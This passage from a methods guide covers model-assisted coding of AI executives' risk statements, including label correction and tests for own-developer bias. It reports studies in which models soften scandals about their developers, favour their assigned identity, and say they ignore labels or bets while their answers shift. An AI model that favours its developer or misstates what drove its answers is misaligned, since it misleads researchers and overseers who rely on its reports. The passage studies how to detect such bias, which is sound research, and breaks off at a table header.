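where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label (1 for concerned, 0 otherwise), $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 for statements in the gold sample and 0 for the rest, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selection. The average of the corrected values is the estimate. The full method can also use other information, such as the venue, to improve the predictions.

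Suppose, with invented figures, that a model marks 40% of 2,000 statements as concerned. People code a random 200 of them, so $\pi_i$ is 0.1. On those 200 statements, the model marks 76 (38%) as concerned and people mark 62 (31%). The model has counted 14 too many, and each gold statement stands for ten in the full set. The corrected share is

$$0.40 + \frac{10 \times (62 - 76)}{2000} = 0.40 - 0.07 = 0.33$$

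The correction also widens the margin of error. Suppose the model wrongly marked 24 of the gold statements as concerned and missed ten, which accounts for the 14 extra. The corrected estimate is then 33%, with a 95% margin of about ±5.6 points. Treating the model's 2,000 labels as correct would have given 40% ± 2.1 points, which looks more precise but is probably wrong. Using the 200 human labels alone would have given 31% ± 6.4 points. In this example, adding the model's labels improves precision about as much as adding 60 human labels would have.

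Baumann and colleagues found false differences in about 10% of tests that used only 100 human labels, compared with 30 to 40% of tests that mixed human and model labels without correcting them. Correcting the labels reduced false differences to the expected level, but it also made the tests miss more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points. A study that corrects its labels may therefore fail to detect a modest change in a speaker's position, and shouldn't report that failure as evidence that the position stayed the same.

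The correction works even if the model is badly biased, provided that the researcher knows each statement's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. The chances needn't be equal, because the formula adjusts for the differences, so the researcher can have people code every statement on which the models disagreed and a random tenth of the rest. The gold statements can't include any that the researcher used to revise the prompt, because the model would make unusually few errors on those and the correction would be too small.

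The correction also treats the human labels as correct. If Amodei's reputation influenced the coders, the correction moves the model's labels towards their bias. Masking names in the gold sample is therefore as important as in a study without a model.

Each speaker's score needs a separate correction. If the model overcounts one speaker's concern by 14 points and makes no net error for another with the same number of statements, its average error is 7 points. Subtracting 7 from both scores would leave the false 14-point gap unchanged.

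### How many statements to code by hand

The size of the gold sample depends on how precise the comparison has to be and how often the model makes mistakes. The table continues the invented example, in which the model mislabels 17% of statements and people mark 31% as concerned.

| Desired 95% margin | Gold statements per speaker, with a model | Hand-coded statements per speaker, without one |
|---|---|---|
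| ±10 points on one speaker's share | 64 | 83 |
| ±5 points on one speaker's share | 254 | 329 |
| ±10 points on the difference between two speakers | 127 | 165 |

About 130 gold statements per speaker is therefore a reasonable starting point for finding large differences, though a study that also compares years would need more. If the model mislabelled only 5% of statements, and its errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, about 40 per speaker would be enough for the comparison in the last row.

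Many executives haven't made enough statements for this calculation to favour a model. When a sample includes much of a speaker's record, a smaller one gives the same precision. If the table calls for *n* statements and the speaker made only *N*, the required number falls to

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)/N}$$

Suppose five executives have made 60 relevant statements each. The number that must be hand-coded then falls from the 127 in the table to 41 per speaker, or 205 of the 300 statements in the study. Using the model would save coding the other 95 by hand, which would take one coder less than five hours at three minutes each. Writing and testing the prompt would probably take longer, and the researcher would need extra hand-coded statements to revise it. Coding all 300 by hand is less work and leaves no sampling error to correct.

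A model is more useful when there are thousands of statements per speaker, especially for finding rare warnings and tracking changes from month to month. Even then, people should code the statements on which models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends using disagreement between models to find hard cases and improve the codebook, then reporting a range of results for texts that remain ambiguous. Clearer rules reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models, so spending an hour deciding how to code "if we build it poorly" may improve the data more than spending it choosing between models.

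## When a model rates the leaders of its own developer

A researcher who uses Claude to code Amodei's statements about catastrophe is rating him with a tool that his own company built. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, chose Claude's training data, wrote the principles that describe its character and decided which of its answers to reward. The same is true when researchers use GPT to code Altman's statements, Gemini to code Hassabis's or Pichai's, or Grok to code Musk's.

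Own-developer bias occurs when a model scores a speaker differently because that speaker leads the company that built the model. It matters only if it changes some speakers' scores more than others', because that distorts the comparisons readers care about most, such as Amodei against Altman. Comparing the model's scores with human labels can reveal the bias, but a human-labeled sample of 130 statements per speaker could miss one smaller than about 10 percentage points.

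### Four routes from the developer to the score

The simplest possible source of bias is information about who developed the model. Chat services usually begin each conversation with a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, that includes the model's name and developer. If the model responds more favourably to anything connected with itself, it could also favour the company and, in turn, the person who runs it.

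A model can also learn its developer's view of the leader from training data, which may include company posts and staff writing that present the chief executive as thoughtful and responsible. This portrayal could affect the score even if the model had no information about its own name, as long as it recognised the speaker's name.

Training could also bias a model toward the leader's views on risk. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which discusses the company's role in a safe transition to very powerful AI. A model trained on such material might treat Amodei's warnings as common sense and code them as mild, while coding a dismissal of risk as extreme. It would then code a rival's statements the same way if the rival talked like Amodei.

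Finally, a model may interpret hedges the way its developer's staff would, because the staff write guidelines and examples for training and have their own habits of speech. The phrase "if we build them poorly" might be the normal way to express grave concern at one company and a routine caveat at another.

Masking the speaker's name should weaken the effects of identity and reputation, but it would not change the effects of the model's learned views or reading habits, which depend only on the statement's wording.

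### How models discuss their developers' scandals

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about the companies that built them. They collected two years of coverage from the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a technology forum, and used a model to find the most damaging stories. After adding others by hand, including some that policy and journalism experts suggested, they had 206 negative stories about seven companies.

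Twenty-one models, three from each company, then discussed the stories in response to 25 prompt templates. The questions included whether an article was accurate, whether it was grounds for a boycott and what important facts it left out. Three templates concerned the company's management, its chief executive by name, and whether it should change its leadership. Other models rated the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for answers that were kinder to the company. Each answer's score was the average of its three ratings.

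Comparing these averages directly would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder about everything. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this model:

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how favorably model *i* treats stories in general, $\beta_j$ is how favorably models treat story *j*, $\gamma_k$ is how generous judge *k* is, and $\nu_t$ is the effect of the prompt. The term $\chi$ is +½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is the residual. The quantity of interest is $\theta_c$, the extra favor that company *c*'s models show their own company.

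Suppose, with invented scores, that company A's models give stories about A an average rating of 3.0 and stories about B 2.6, a gap of 0.4. Models from companies with no stake in either average 2.5 and 2.4, a gap of 0.1. A's models therefore rate A 0.3 points higher, relative to B, than the stories themselves would explain. Finke and Casper divide this by four, the number of points between the lowest and highest rating, to get a partiality of 0.075. A value of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave the highest rating to stories about their own company and the lowest to stories about the others.

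The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the results of repeating the analysis for models from the same companies when those models acted as judges.

| Company | Partiality when answering | Partiality when judging |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | +0.003 (−0.023 to 0.022) |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | +0.007 (−0.012 to 0.045) |
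| Anthropic | +0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | −0.005 (−0.023 to 0.013) |
| OpenAI | +0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | +0.001 (−0.013 to 0.017) |
| Alibaba | +0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | +0.016 (−0.010 to 0.038) |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | +0.004 (−0.016 to 0.020) |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.004 (−0.019 to 0.013) |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave kinder answers about their own companies' scandals, and each of the four results is very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable effect. One of the kindest answers was about a report that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 dismissed it as a "transient reasoning quirk".

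xAI's figure amounts to 0.59 points on the five-point scale and OpenAI's to 0.14. A scale of concern from −2 to +2 also spans four points, so biases of the same size would move a leader by the same amounts. The larger one could easily reverse the order of two executives, while the smaller one would usually be lost in the margin of error. These are only illustrations, because a model might be more or less partial when coding than when discussing a scandal.

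The study was itself slightly circular, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the most damaging stories, including those about Google. This probably didn't affect the results much, because the analysis compares how different models treat the same story.

Finke and Casper also estimated partiality for each model. At all four companies where they found an effect, the newest and most capable model had the lowest estimate, though two of xAI's models tied. The differences were often tiny. For example, GPT-5.5 scored +0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scored +0.032. Newer models may be fairer, but they may also be better at recognising a test, as Finke and Casper point out.

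A keyword search for doubts about whether a story was genuine matched 22% of answers about Anthropic from the company's own models, and 9% of those models' answers about other companies. A model with this tendency might treat a leaked memo from its developer's chief executive as possibly fake. All the refusals that Finke and Casper found came from Anthropic's models. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 cited a conflict of interest and declined to answer whether to boycott Anthropic. If a model declined to label some statements by its developer's leaders, the missing labels wouldn't be a random sample.

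The experiment can't show why four companies' models were partial to their own developers. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have intended this, that it might be a side effect of training on employees' writing, or that a model might have developed a goal of protecting its developer. The side-effect explanation fits the reputation and reading-habit routes, but the data don't favor it over the other two.

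### The same companies' models as judges

The judging results are more relevant to coding, because a judge reads a text and applies a written rubric, just as a model does when it codes statements. None of the seven companies' models showed detectable partiality as judges. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the confidence intervals rule out an average shift of more than about 0.1 points in either direction on the five-point scale.

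Finke and Casper explain that the judges didn't know which model had written each answer, so they could have favoured their own company's models only by guessing. But the prompt did tell them which company the story was about, and this test examined whether that affected their judgements. Claude, for instance, did not on average treat answers about Anthropic differently.

This is good evidence that a detailed rubric can keep a model's bias toward its developer out of its ratings, but the judges rated what another AI had written about a company, not the words of the company's leader. It also isn't clear how such a bias would affect a judge's rating of how favorable an answer is. The judge might treat a flattering answer as merely accurate and score it too low, or overlook the harshness of a critical one and score it too high. If a judge did both, the errors could cancel out.

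### Telling a model what it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested the identity route directly by changing what models were told about themselves. In their word-association task, a model receives a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. A model with no preference would match its own name with pleasant words, and the rival's with unpleasant ones, about half the time.

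On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave self-favouring answers for 87% to 98% of the words. Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model. The preference disappeared, and GPT-4o gave self-favouring answers 51% of the time when compared with Claude and 53% when compared with Gemini.

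The API version had no system prompt telling it what it was. When Lehr and colleagues added one line identifying it as ChatGPT, the figures rose to 91% and 94%. When the line identified it as the rival model, the figures fell below 1%.

The same switch affected how the models treated companies and chief executives. The table shows the percentage of answers that favoured the tested model's own side.

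| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
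| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

All four preferences between companies reversed when the assigned identity changed. Preferences between chief executives shifted in the same direction, significantly in three of the four comparisons, but none reversed. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured Pichai over Altman. Lehr and colleagues think fame explains this, since both models ranked Pichai first, then Altman, then the less well-known Amodei. Training therefore influenced the preferences between executives more than the assigned identity did.

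A model's assigned identity can also bias it toward a developer that has no reputation. Lehr and colleagues told models that they were Kingo, a fictitious model built by a fictitious company called Ramp AI. The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI, a preference they could not have learned from training text.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether a model told "You are ChatGPT" was just playing the part of a loyal product by also telling the models to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preferences didn't change, and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly. They conclude that role-playing isn't the explanation. Whether the preferences come from role-playing matters less to someone coding statements, because the label would be wrong either way.

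A word-association task is very different from reading an interview. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that such associations don't always carry over into decisions. GPT-4o, for example, links men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when choosing candidates for them. They therefore had models evaluate a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot, each linked to one model or another. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, usually by less than a quarter of a point.

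The results for chief executives come from only two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both are now old. Similar tests of self-preference on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families showed the same pattern, but for the models' own names rather than for chief executives. Even so, researchers running a coding study should save and report the system prompt, because a pilot in a chat window and a full run through the API may give the model different information about its identity.

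### Newer models on everyday questions

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define "value leakage" as a model's own preferences influencing its answer against the user's wishes. In their tests, they mention a company in a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the company.

In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. The difference was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no overall bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

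The model's assessment of the particular investment could explain these answers, but not the results of another test. In that test, the user quoted a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tagged a company, then asked whether any company would reach AGI through language models. Opus 4.7 put the probability about 3 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Gemini put it 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, but most of this difference came from one of three wordings of the question. Prompt wording can therefore affect the apparent bias as well as the score.

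In the test closest to coding statements, a user asked for research papers to help them choose between an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller one at another. One paper that Claude Fable 5 cited argues that employees can reshape dull jobs. The model cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user already worked there. A judge model also rated its descriptions of the same paper as more favourable to leaving in the first situation (60 against 53 out of 100). A model summarising an interview with its developer's leader could show a similar bias by selecting favourable passages or paraphrasing generously.

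Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents, models that can open files and run programs, to pick the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but random labels attributed them to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over Claude 3 Opus on general questions but not on the proofs. Beliefs about which model is more capable may explain part of this, although the agents' stated opinions of the models didn't fully match their choices. An agent running Alibaba's Qwen also favoured the Anthropic labels, so a model from another developer isn't necessarily neutral.

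Keeping the labels out of the model's input was more reliable than asking the model to ignore them. When the instructions said to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's didn't. When they said to load only the questions and answers, both became unbiased because neither was reading the labels any more.

The models' explanations did not reliably reveal bias. A judge model found no mention of possible bias, or of using the labels, in anything the agents wrote to the user. In a separate test involving a bet that would send money to a good cause, Claude models often said they were ignoring the bet even as they revised their estimates until the good cause won. A model coder's statement that it treated Amodei like anyone else is therefore weak evidence that it did.

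These results partly conflict with those of Finke and Casper, who found GPT-5.5 slightly partial to OpenAI. The tasks may explain the difference, since defending a company against criticism isn't the same as making a forecast. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which could make Claude look worse than its rivals. The company effects they found are mostly small, and a model that shows none may have no preference for its developer in that setting.

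### Which way would the bias push a risk score?

In all three studies, it was clear beforehand which answers would favour the model's company, such as calling a scandal minor or recommending the company's job offer. When a model scores concern about catastrophe, it is not obvious whether a high or a low score would be more flattering.

Claude could score Amodei's concern about AI risk too high or too low. Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes the dangers seriously, so Claude might treat concern as a virtue, give Amodei full credit for the warning in his Davos answer and overlook his scepticism about "doomerism". But "doomer" is an insult, and critics have accused Anthropic of bringing an export ban on itself through its own statements. Claude might therefore treat concern as a liability, emphasise Amodei's confidence that people can address the risk and give him a lower score.

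A third possibility is that a model makes its developer's leader seem balanced by rating the most alarming statements as less alarming than they are and the most dismissive ones as less dismissive. The leader's average rating might not change at all, but the leader would look more consistent than he or she was.

The direction of the bias could also vary by company. Suppose, with invented figures, that two leaders' true positions are +1.0 and +0.6, and that each leader is coded by their own company's model. The first model adds 0.3 to its leader's score, and the second subtracts 0.3. The average bias is zero, but the gap between the leaders grows from 0.4 to 1.0. A researcher who only checked whether models raise their own leaders' scores on average would miss this. Each model needs a separate test that allows for a shift in either direction. Each field of the codebook may need one too, since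 a model could raise a warning's severity score while lowering its likelihood score.

### How far the results carry over

None of the three studies had a model apply a codebook to statements about risk by its own developer's leader. Together they make it plausible that a model's scores could depend on who built it, but they don't provide a number that a researcher could subtract from Amodei's or Altman's score to correct for this.

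The judges in *Corporate Loyalty* were impartial on average when following detailed rubrics, which is the most reassuring evidence. A codebook that requires the model to quote the speaker and choose among defined labels leaves similarly little room for favouritism. Own-developer bias is probably negligible for explicit statements, such as a stated percentage. It is more of a concern for hedged statements because they have more than one defensible label. Party names also changed how people and models coded vague sentences about immigration.

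If a model always adds 0.2 to the score of its developer's leader, the error cancels out when a researcher compares that leader's statements from 2023 and 2025, but not when the researcher compares that leader with another company's. The bias would also affect the leader's trend over time if the researcher switched to another developer's model partway through, or if the bias were stronger for recent controversies than for old ones.

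### A real case of exposure

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues shows how easily a model can end up coding statements by its own developer's leader. Altman was a guest in episodes 367 and 419, Pichai in episode 471 and Hassabis in episode 475. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final decision at every step, so it determined the summary of what Altman had said about AI, the conclusions drawn from it and whether each conclusion was optimistic or pessimistic.

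One of those conclusions was that AI would eliminate some jobs, improve others and create new ones, leading to a better and richer society. The label was "optimistic", and few human coders would disagree. The analysis also covered Altman's views on existential risk, which are harder to label, and those of Pichai and Hassabis.

No Google model took part, so comparing Altman with Hassabis in these data means comparing a leader whose own company's model made the final coding decisions with one who had only outside coders. The speakers' names were also visible to the models, at least in the later stages, where the models' descriptions of each disagreement include them.

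This exposure can hardly have affected the main findings of Koçak and colleagues, because Altman accounts for only two of 364 guest appearances and the study compares optimists with pessimists rather than leaders of different companies. It could matter more in a study of a dozen executives, where he would be a twelfth of the sample. Researchers could use the two worker models' separate answers to partly check whether GPT-4.1 overruled them more often for Altman than for other guests, and in which direction. But the worker models' developers, DeepSeek and Anthropic, compete with OpenAI, so their labels aren't a neutral standard either.

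## Designing a panel that exposes own-developer bias

If Claude gives Amodei a higher score than GPT does, the reason may be that Claude scores everyone higher. To test for own-developer bias, a researcher must check whether Claude's score for Amodei is higher than its scores for other leaders would predict. This requires models from several developers, with each model scoring every leader.

### The crossed panel

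In a crossed panel, every model scores every leader, using the same statements and the same prompt. Each model's average score for a leader is then the sum of four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{speaker} + \text{coder} + \text{own-developer effect} + \text{error}$$

The speaker part is the leader's expressed position, and the coder part is how high or low the model scores people in general. The own-developer effect applies only when the leader runs the company that built the model. The error is everything else, such as one model misreading one leader's jokes.

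In the invented table below, leader A runs the company that built model A, and likewise for B and C. The leaders' true positions are +1.2, +0.4 and −0.4. Model B scores everyone 0.3 lower than the other two models, and each model adds 0.3 to the score of its own developer's leader. For simplicity, the scores contain no other error. Own-developer scores are in bold.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
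|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | **+1.6** | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Leader B | +0.5 | **+0.5** | +0.5 |
| Leader C | −0.3 | −0.6 | **0.0** |

Model B's favouritism towards leader B and its general severity cancel out, so all three models give leader B the same score. Anyone who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that model B was unbiased.

The whole table reveals the bias. The three scores on the diagonal average 0.7 and the other six average 0.4, so the difference is 0.3, which is the bias built into the example. The subtraction works because each leader appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, and so does each model. Both averages therefore contain the same average speaker part, $\bar{s}$, and the same average coder part, $\bar{c}$. If *b* is the average own-developer effect, then, apart from error,

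$$\text{diagonal mean} - \text{mean of the rest} = (\bar{s} + \bar{c} + b) - (\bar{s} + \bar{c}) = b$$

This shortcut needs exactly one model for each leader. If the panel has extra leaders or models, or includes both Hassabis and Pichai for Google, a regression with terms for each leader, each model and the own-developer pairings can estimate the same bias.

The researcher should also estimate the effect for each leader, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Suppose model B gives leader A a score of +1.0, and model A scores leader C, who runs neither company, 0.3 higher than model B does. Without favouritism, model A should therefore give leader A about +1.3, but it gives +1.6. Using leader B and model C in place of leader C and model B also predicts +1.3.

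These separate estimates are much less precise than the average. In a three-by-three panel, if the error in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% margin is about ±0.14 on the average effect and ±0.31 on one leader's effect. A panel of this size could detect an average bias of 0.3 but would be little help in identifying whose model was responsible.

Some of that error could also look like favouritism by chance. A simple check is to pair the leaders with the models in every possible way and see whether the true pairing gives the largest difference. With three leaders there are only six pairings, so the true one would rank first by chance one time in six. Using five leaders, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, gives 120 pairings and lowers that probability to one in 120.

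The panel compares how a model scores its own developer's leader with how it scores rival leaders, so a bias against rivals would produce the same result as a bias towards its own leader. Distinguishing the two requires both a model whose developer has no leader in the study and statements by people outside the industry. Some pairings are also hard to classify. GPT's score for Nadella, for example, is not an own-developer score, but it does not clearly belong with the rest either, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

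Two practical problems can produce a false result. First, models may skip different statements. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had three models score sentences from party manifestos. GPT-4o marked only 4% of the sentences as relevant, against 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. The comparison should therefore use only the statements that all the models scored. Second, a clerical error can assign ratings to the wrong executives. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had to correct a dataset after an import error attached 154 of GPT's 961 ratings to the wrong parties. In a small panel of executives, one swapped row could create a false own-developer effect or hide a real one.

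### Biases that all the models share

Suppose all three models have learned that leader A tends to worry about AI risk, and each adds 0.4 to A's score. The first row becomes +2.0, +1.4 and +1.7. The diagonal average rises to 0.83 and the average of the other cells to 0.53, so the estimated own-developer effect is still 0.3. The extra 0.4 appears to be part of leader A's position, and the models agree with one another as closely as before.

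Language models give similar estimates of AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%.

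If the 241 answers were independent judgments, the average of 10.2% would have a 95% margin of about ±0.6 percentage points, which is implausibly precise for a question on which experts disagree so widely. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, as shaped by the companies' training, rather than judging independently. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Answers also varied less among newer models, so replacing old models with current ones may make a panel more uniform.

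Kauk asked the models for their own estimates, which is a different task from coding somebody else's statement. Still, a model whose default answer is 10% might code an executive who says "about 10%" as moderate, and if it did, a panel of such models would all give the same code.

Recent panels that place political parties have had the same difficulty. Gara used nine models from eight laboratories to place parties in the Middle East and North Africa on 16 scales, each running from −10 to +10. Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.86, and stayed there as the panel grew from five models to nine. But the models were answering from memory, so they had agreed on the parties' reputations. When one model rescored 117 of the items from cited documents, its answers moved by an average of 3.7 points, more than the typical gap of about 2 points between different models. Gara has no independent human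 ratings yet, and says that no statistic calculated from the models alone can show whether they are right.

Gara also found that a wide split between models can come from an ambiguous question. Five models placed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that took power in Syria, near the "anti-regime" end of one scale, and four near the "pro-regime" end. Their answers agreed on the facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the government the group had overthrown or the one it now ran. Researchers who find an own-developer effect should therefore read the passages that produced it, because the split may come from different interpretations of a codebook rule, such as when a condition counts as met.

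Corti and Siraj had an outside benchmark, a survey of country experts covering 25 of the parties. The three models ranked the parties much as the experts did, with correlations of 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. But on a scale from 0 to 5, the models placed parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on environmental protection and 0.83 points greener on climate change. All three models erred in that direction and differed much less from one another, with typical standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.35, so comparing them without the survey would not have revealed the shift.

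But the experts weren't necessarily right. Corti and Siraj think much of the gap exists because manifestos contain parties' promises, while experts judge what parties do. Experts surveyed about Altman would likewise mix his statements with OpenAI's conduct. It is fairer to compare the models with people who code the same passages.

### Masking the speaker

Masking names weakens any bias that depends on who is speaking, so running the crossed panel with and without names can help identify the source of the bias. If the own-developer effect is 0.3 with names and 0.1 without them, the names account for about 0.2. The remaining 0.1 could come from how the model interprets the words or from its recognising the speaker without the name.

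Researchers in finance have tested masking most thoroughly, because a model that recognises a company may remember what happened to its shares. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, replaced the names, places and numbers in transcripts of earnings calls with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. A more aggressive method, which masked the text and then paraphrased it if a model could still identify the company, reduced this to 9%.

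Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, gave models masked company news and asked them to identify the company from four in the same industry and of similar size. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28% for guessing based only on how often each company appeared in the news. Recognising the company doesn't always change a model's answer, though. Restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the model that had recognised the most companies.

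Masking works better when the material has fewer clues. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which hid the names and dates in stock market data, models recovered both in at most 1.5% of attempts. But in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model that saw an undated summary of economic conditions and headlines named the exact month in 81% of queries. GPT-4 could also tell a US politician's party from a single tweet with 93% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*.

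Executives' best-known lines will be even easier to attribute. Removing Altman's name from "lights out for all of us" hides very little, since articles about AI risk have quoted the remark for years. Paraphrasing would disguise it, but would also change the hedges and severity being coded.

Even careful masking can change how a model reads a passage. Wu and colleagues used calls from after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered the outcomes. A one-standard-deviation rise in a model's risk score was associated with a 6.1-point increase in the probability of a credit downgrade when the model read the original text, but only 4.7 to 4.9 points when it read a masked version. Wu and colleagues attribute almost 60% of this drop to the model judging the same supporting passage differently without its context. They give the example of 10,000 layoffs, which could be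 a sign of collapse at a failing shop chain but of discipline at a profitable technology firm.

Names can also mislead a model. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) uses the term "distraction effect" for when a model's general knowledge about a company changes how it reads news about that company, for better or worse.

For executives, a sensible compromise is to replace each name with a role. "Anthropic" becomes "the speaker's company" and "Claude" becomes "the company's AI model", while every hedge and percentage stays. Amodei's "10 to 25%" may identify him, but the coder needs it. The researcher can then copy the test by Dehkordi and colleagues, asking each model to pick the speaker of the masked passage from four people who gave similar interviews in the same year. This should happen after the coding, in a separate conversation,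 so that the question doesn't prompt the model to think about identity while it codes. If the own-developer effect appears only in passages that a model recognises, masking has failed for those passages.

### Swapping the names

A name-swap test attributes the same sentence to different leaders and checks whether the score changes. The words are identical, so any systematic change must come from the name. The party-name experiment on Austrian immigration statements is a good template. Its published version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), tested four models from OpenAI and Meta on every variant of each statement, ten times each.

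Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party, and naming the radical-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The models also responded to the centre-left Social Democrats' name (6.7 points more positive), although human coders hadn't. Labels were most likely to change for statements that the models had labelled neutral when no party was named.

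Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. Corti and Siraj gave a similar instruction while showing the party's name above each batch of sentences, so their scores may partly reflect the parties' reputations. They plan to repeat the study without the names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no consistent difference between parties on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, which suggests that a name matters most when a model strongly associates it with particular views. Models probably also strongly associate Amodei and Zuckerberg with particular views on AI risk.

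A name swap can also detect a bias from a speaker's reputation that all the models share, which a crossed panel of real statements would miss. If every model scores a sentence higher under Amodei's name than under no name, they share a bias, and the researcher can measure it. A name swap can't detect a bias in how models interpret the words, because the words never change.

The attribution has to be believable. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten different attributions. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China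 principle, so it was reacting partly to the mismatch between the speaker and the statement. Attributing "lights out for all of us" to Zuckerberg could cause the same problem.

It is safer to use hedged sentences that any of the leaders might have said, such as the invented "There are serious risks here, and we have to get this right." The sentences shouldn't mention products or personal history, or use well-known phrases. A few people can judge beforehand whether every leader could plausibly have said each sentence. Every version should give the speaker's name and job in the same format, and the model should see each version in a new conversation so that it can't compare them. The researcher should label the file as a test, because it will contain false quotations attributed to real people.

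A model could be biased for or against its own developer. Three of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements when told that the statements were their own.

The required number of sentences depends on the size of the effect. Suppose three models score every sentence under three leaders' names, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the scale from −2 to +2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *δ* at the usual 5% level, the researcher needs

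$$n = \frac{7.84\,k\,(0.6)^2}{\delta^2}$$

sentences, where *k* is 0.5 for the average own-developer effect and 2.5 for one leader's effect.

| Effect to detect | Sentences for the average effect | Sentences for one leader's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 16 | 79 |
| 0.2 points | 36 | 177 |
| 0.1 points | 142 | 706 |

The own-developer effects that Finke and Casper found in discussions of scandals ranged from about 0.14 to 0.59 points on a scale of the same length, so a test with 20 or 30 sentences could easily miss one. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation in the answers. In Kauk's survey, the reliability of a model's estimate was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five. But running 30 sentences five times isn't the same as using 150 sentences, because the result might depend on something peculiar to those 30. With 177 sentences, three names plus a version without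 one, three models and five runs, the test takes 10,620 short requests, which a program can send automatically.

### Choosing which scores to use

Trying to correct own-developer bias by simply ignoring each model's scores for its own developer's leader can make the comparison worse. The table applies this method to the invented panel.

| Leader | True position | Average of all three models | Own model left out | Own model left out, coder differences removed |
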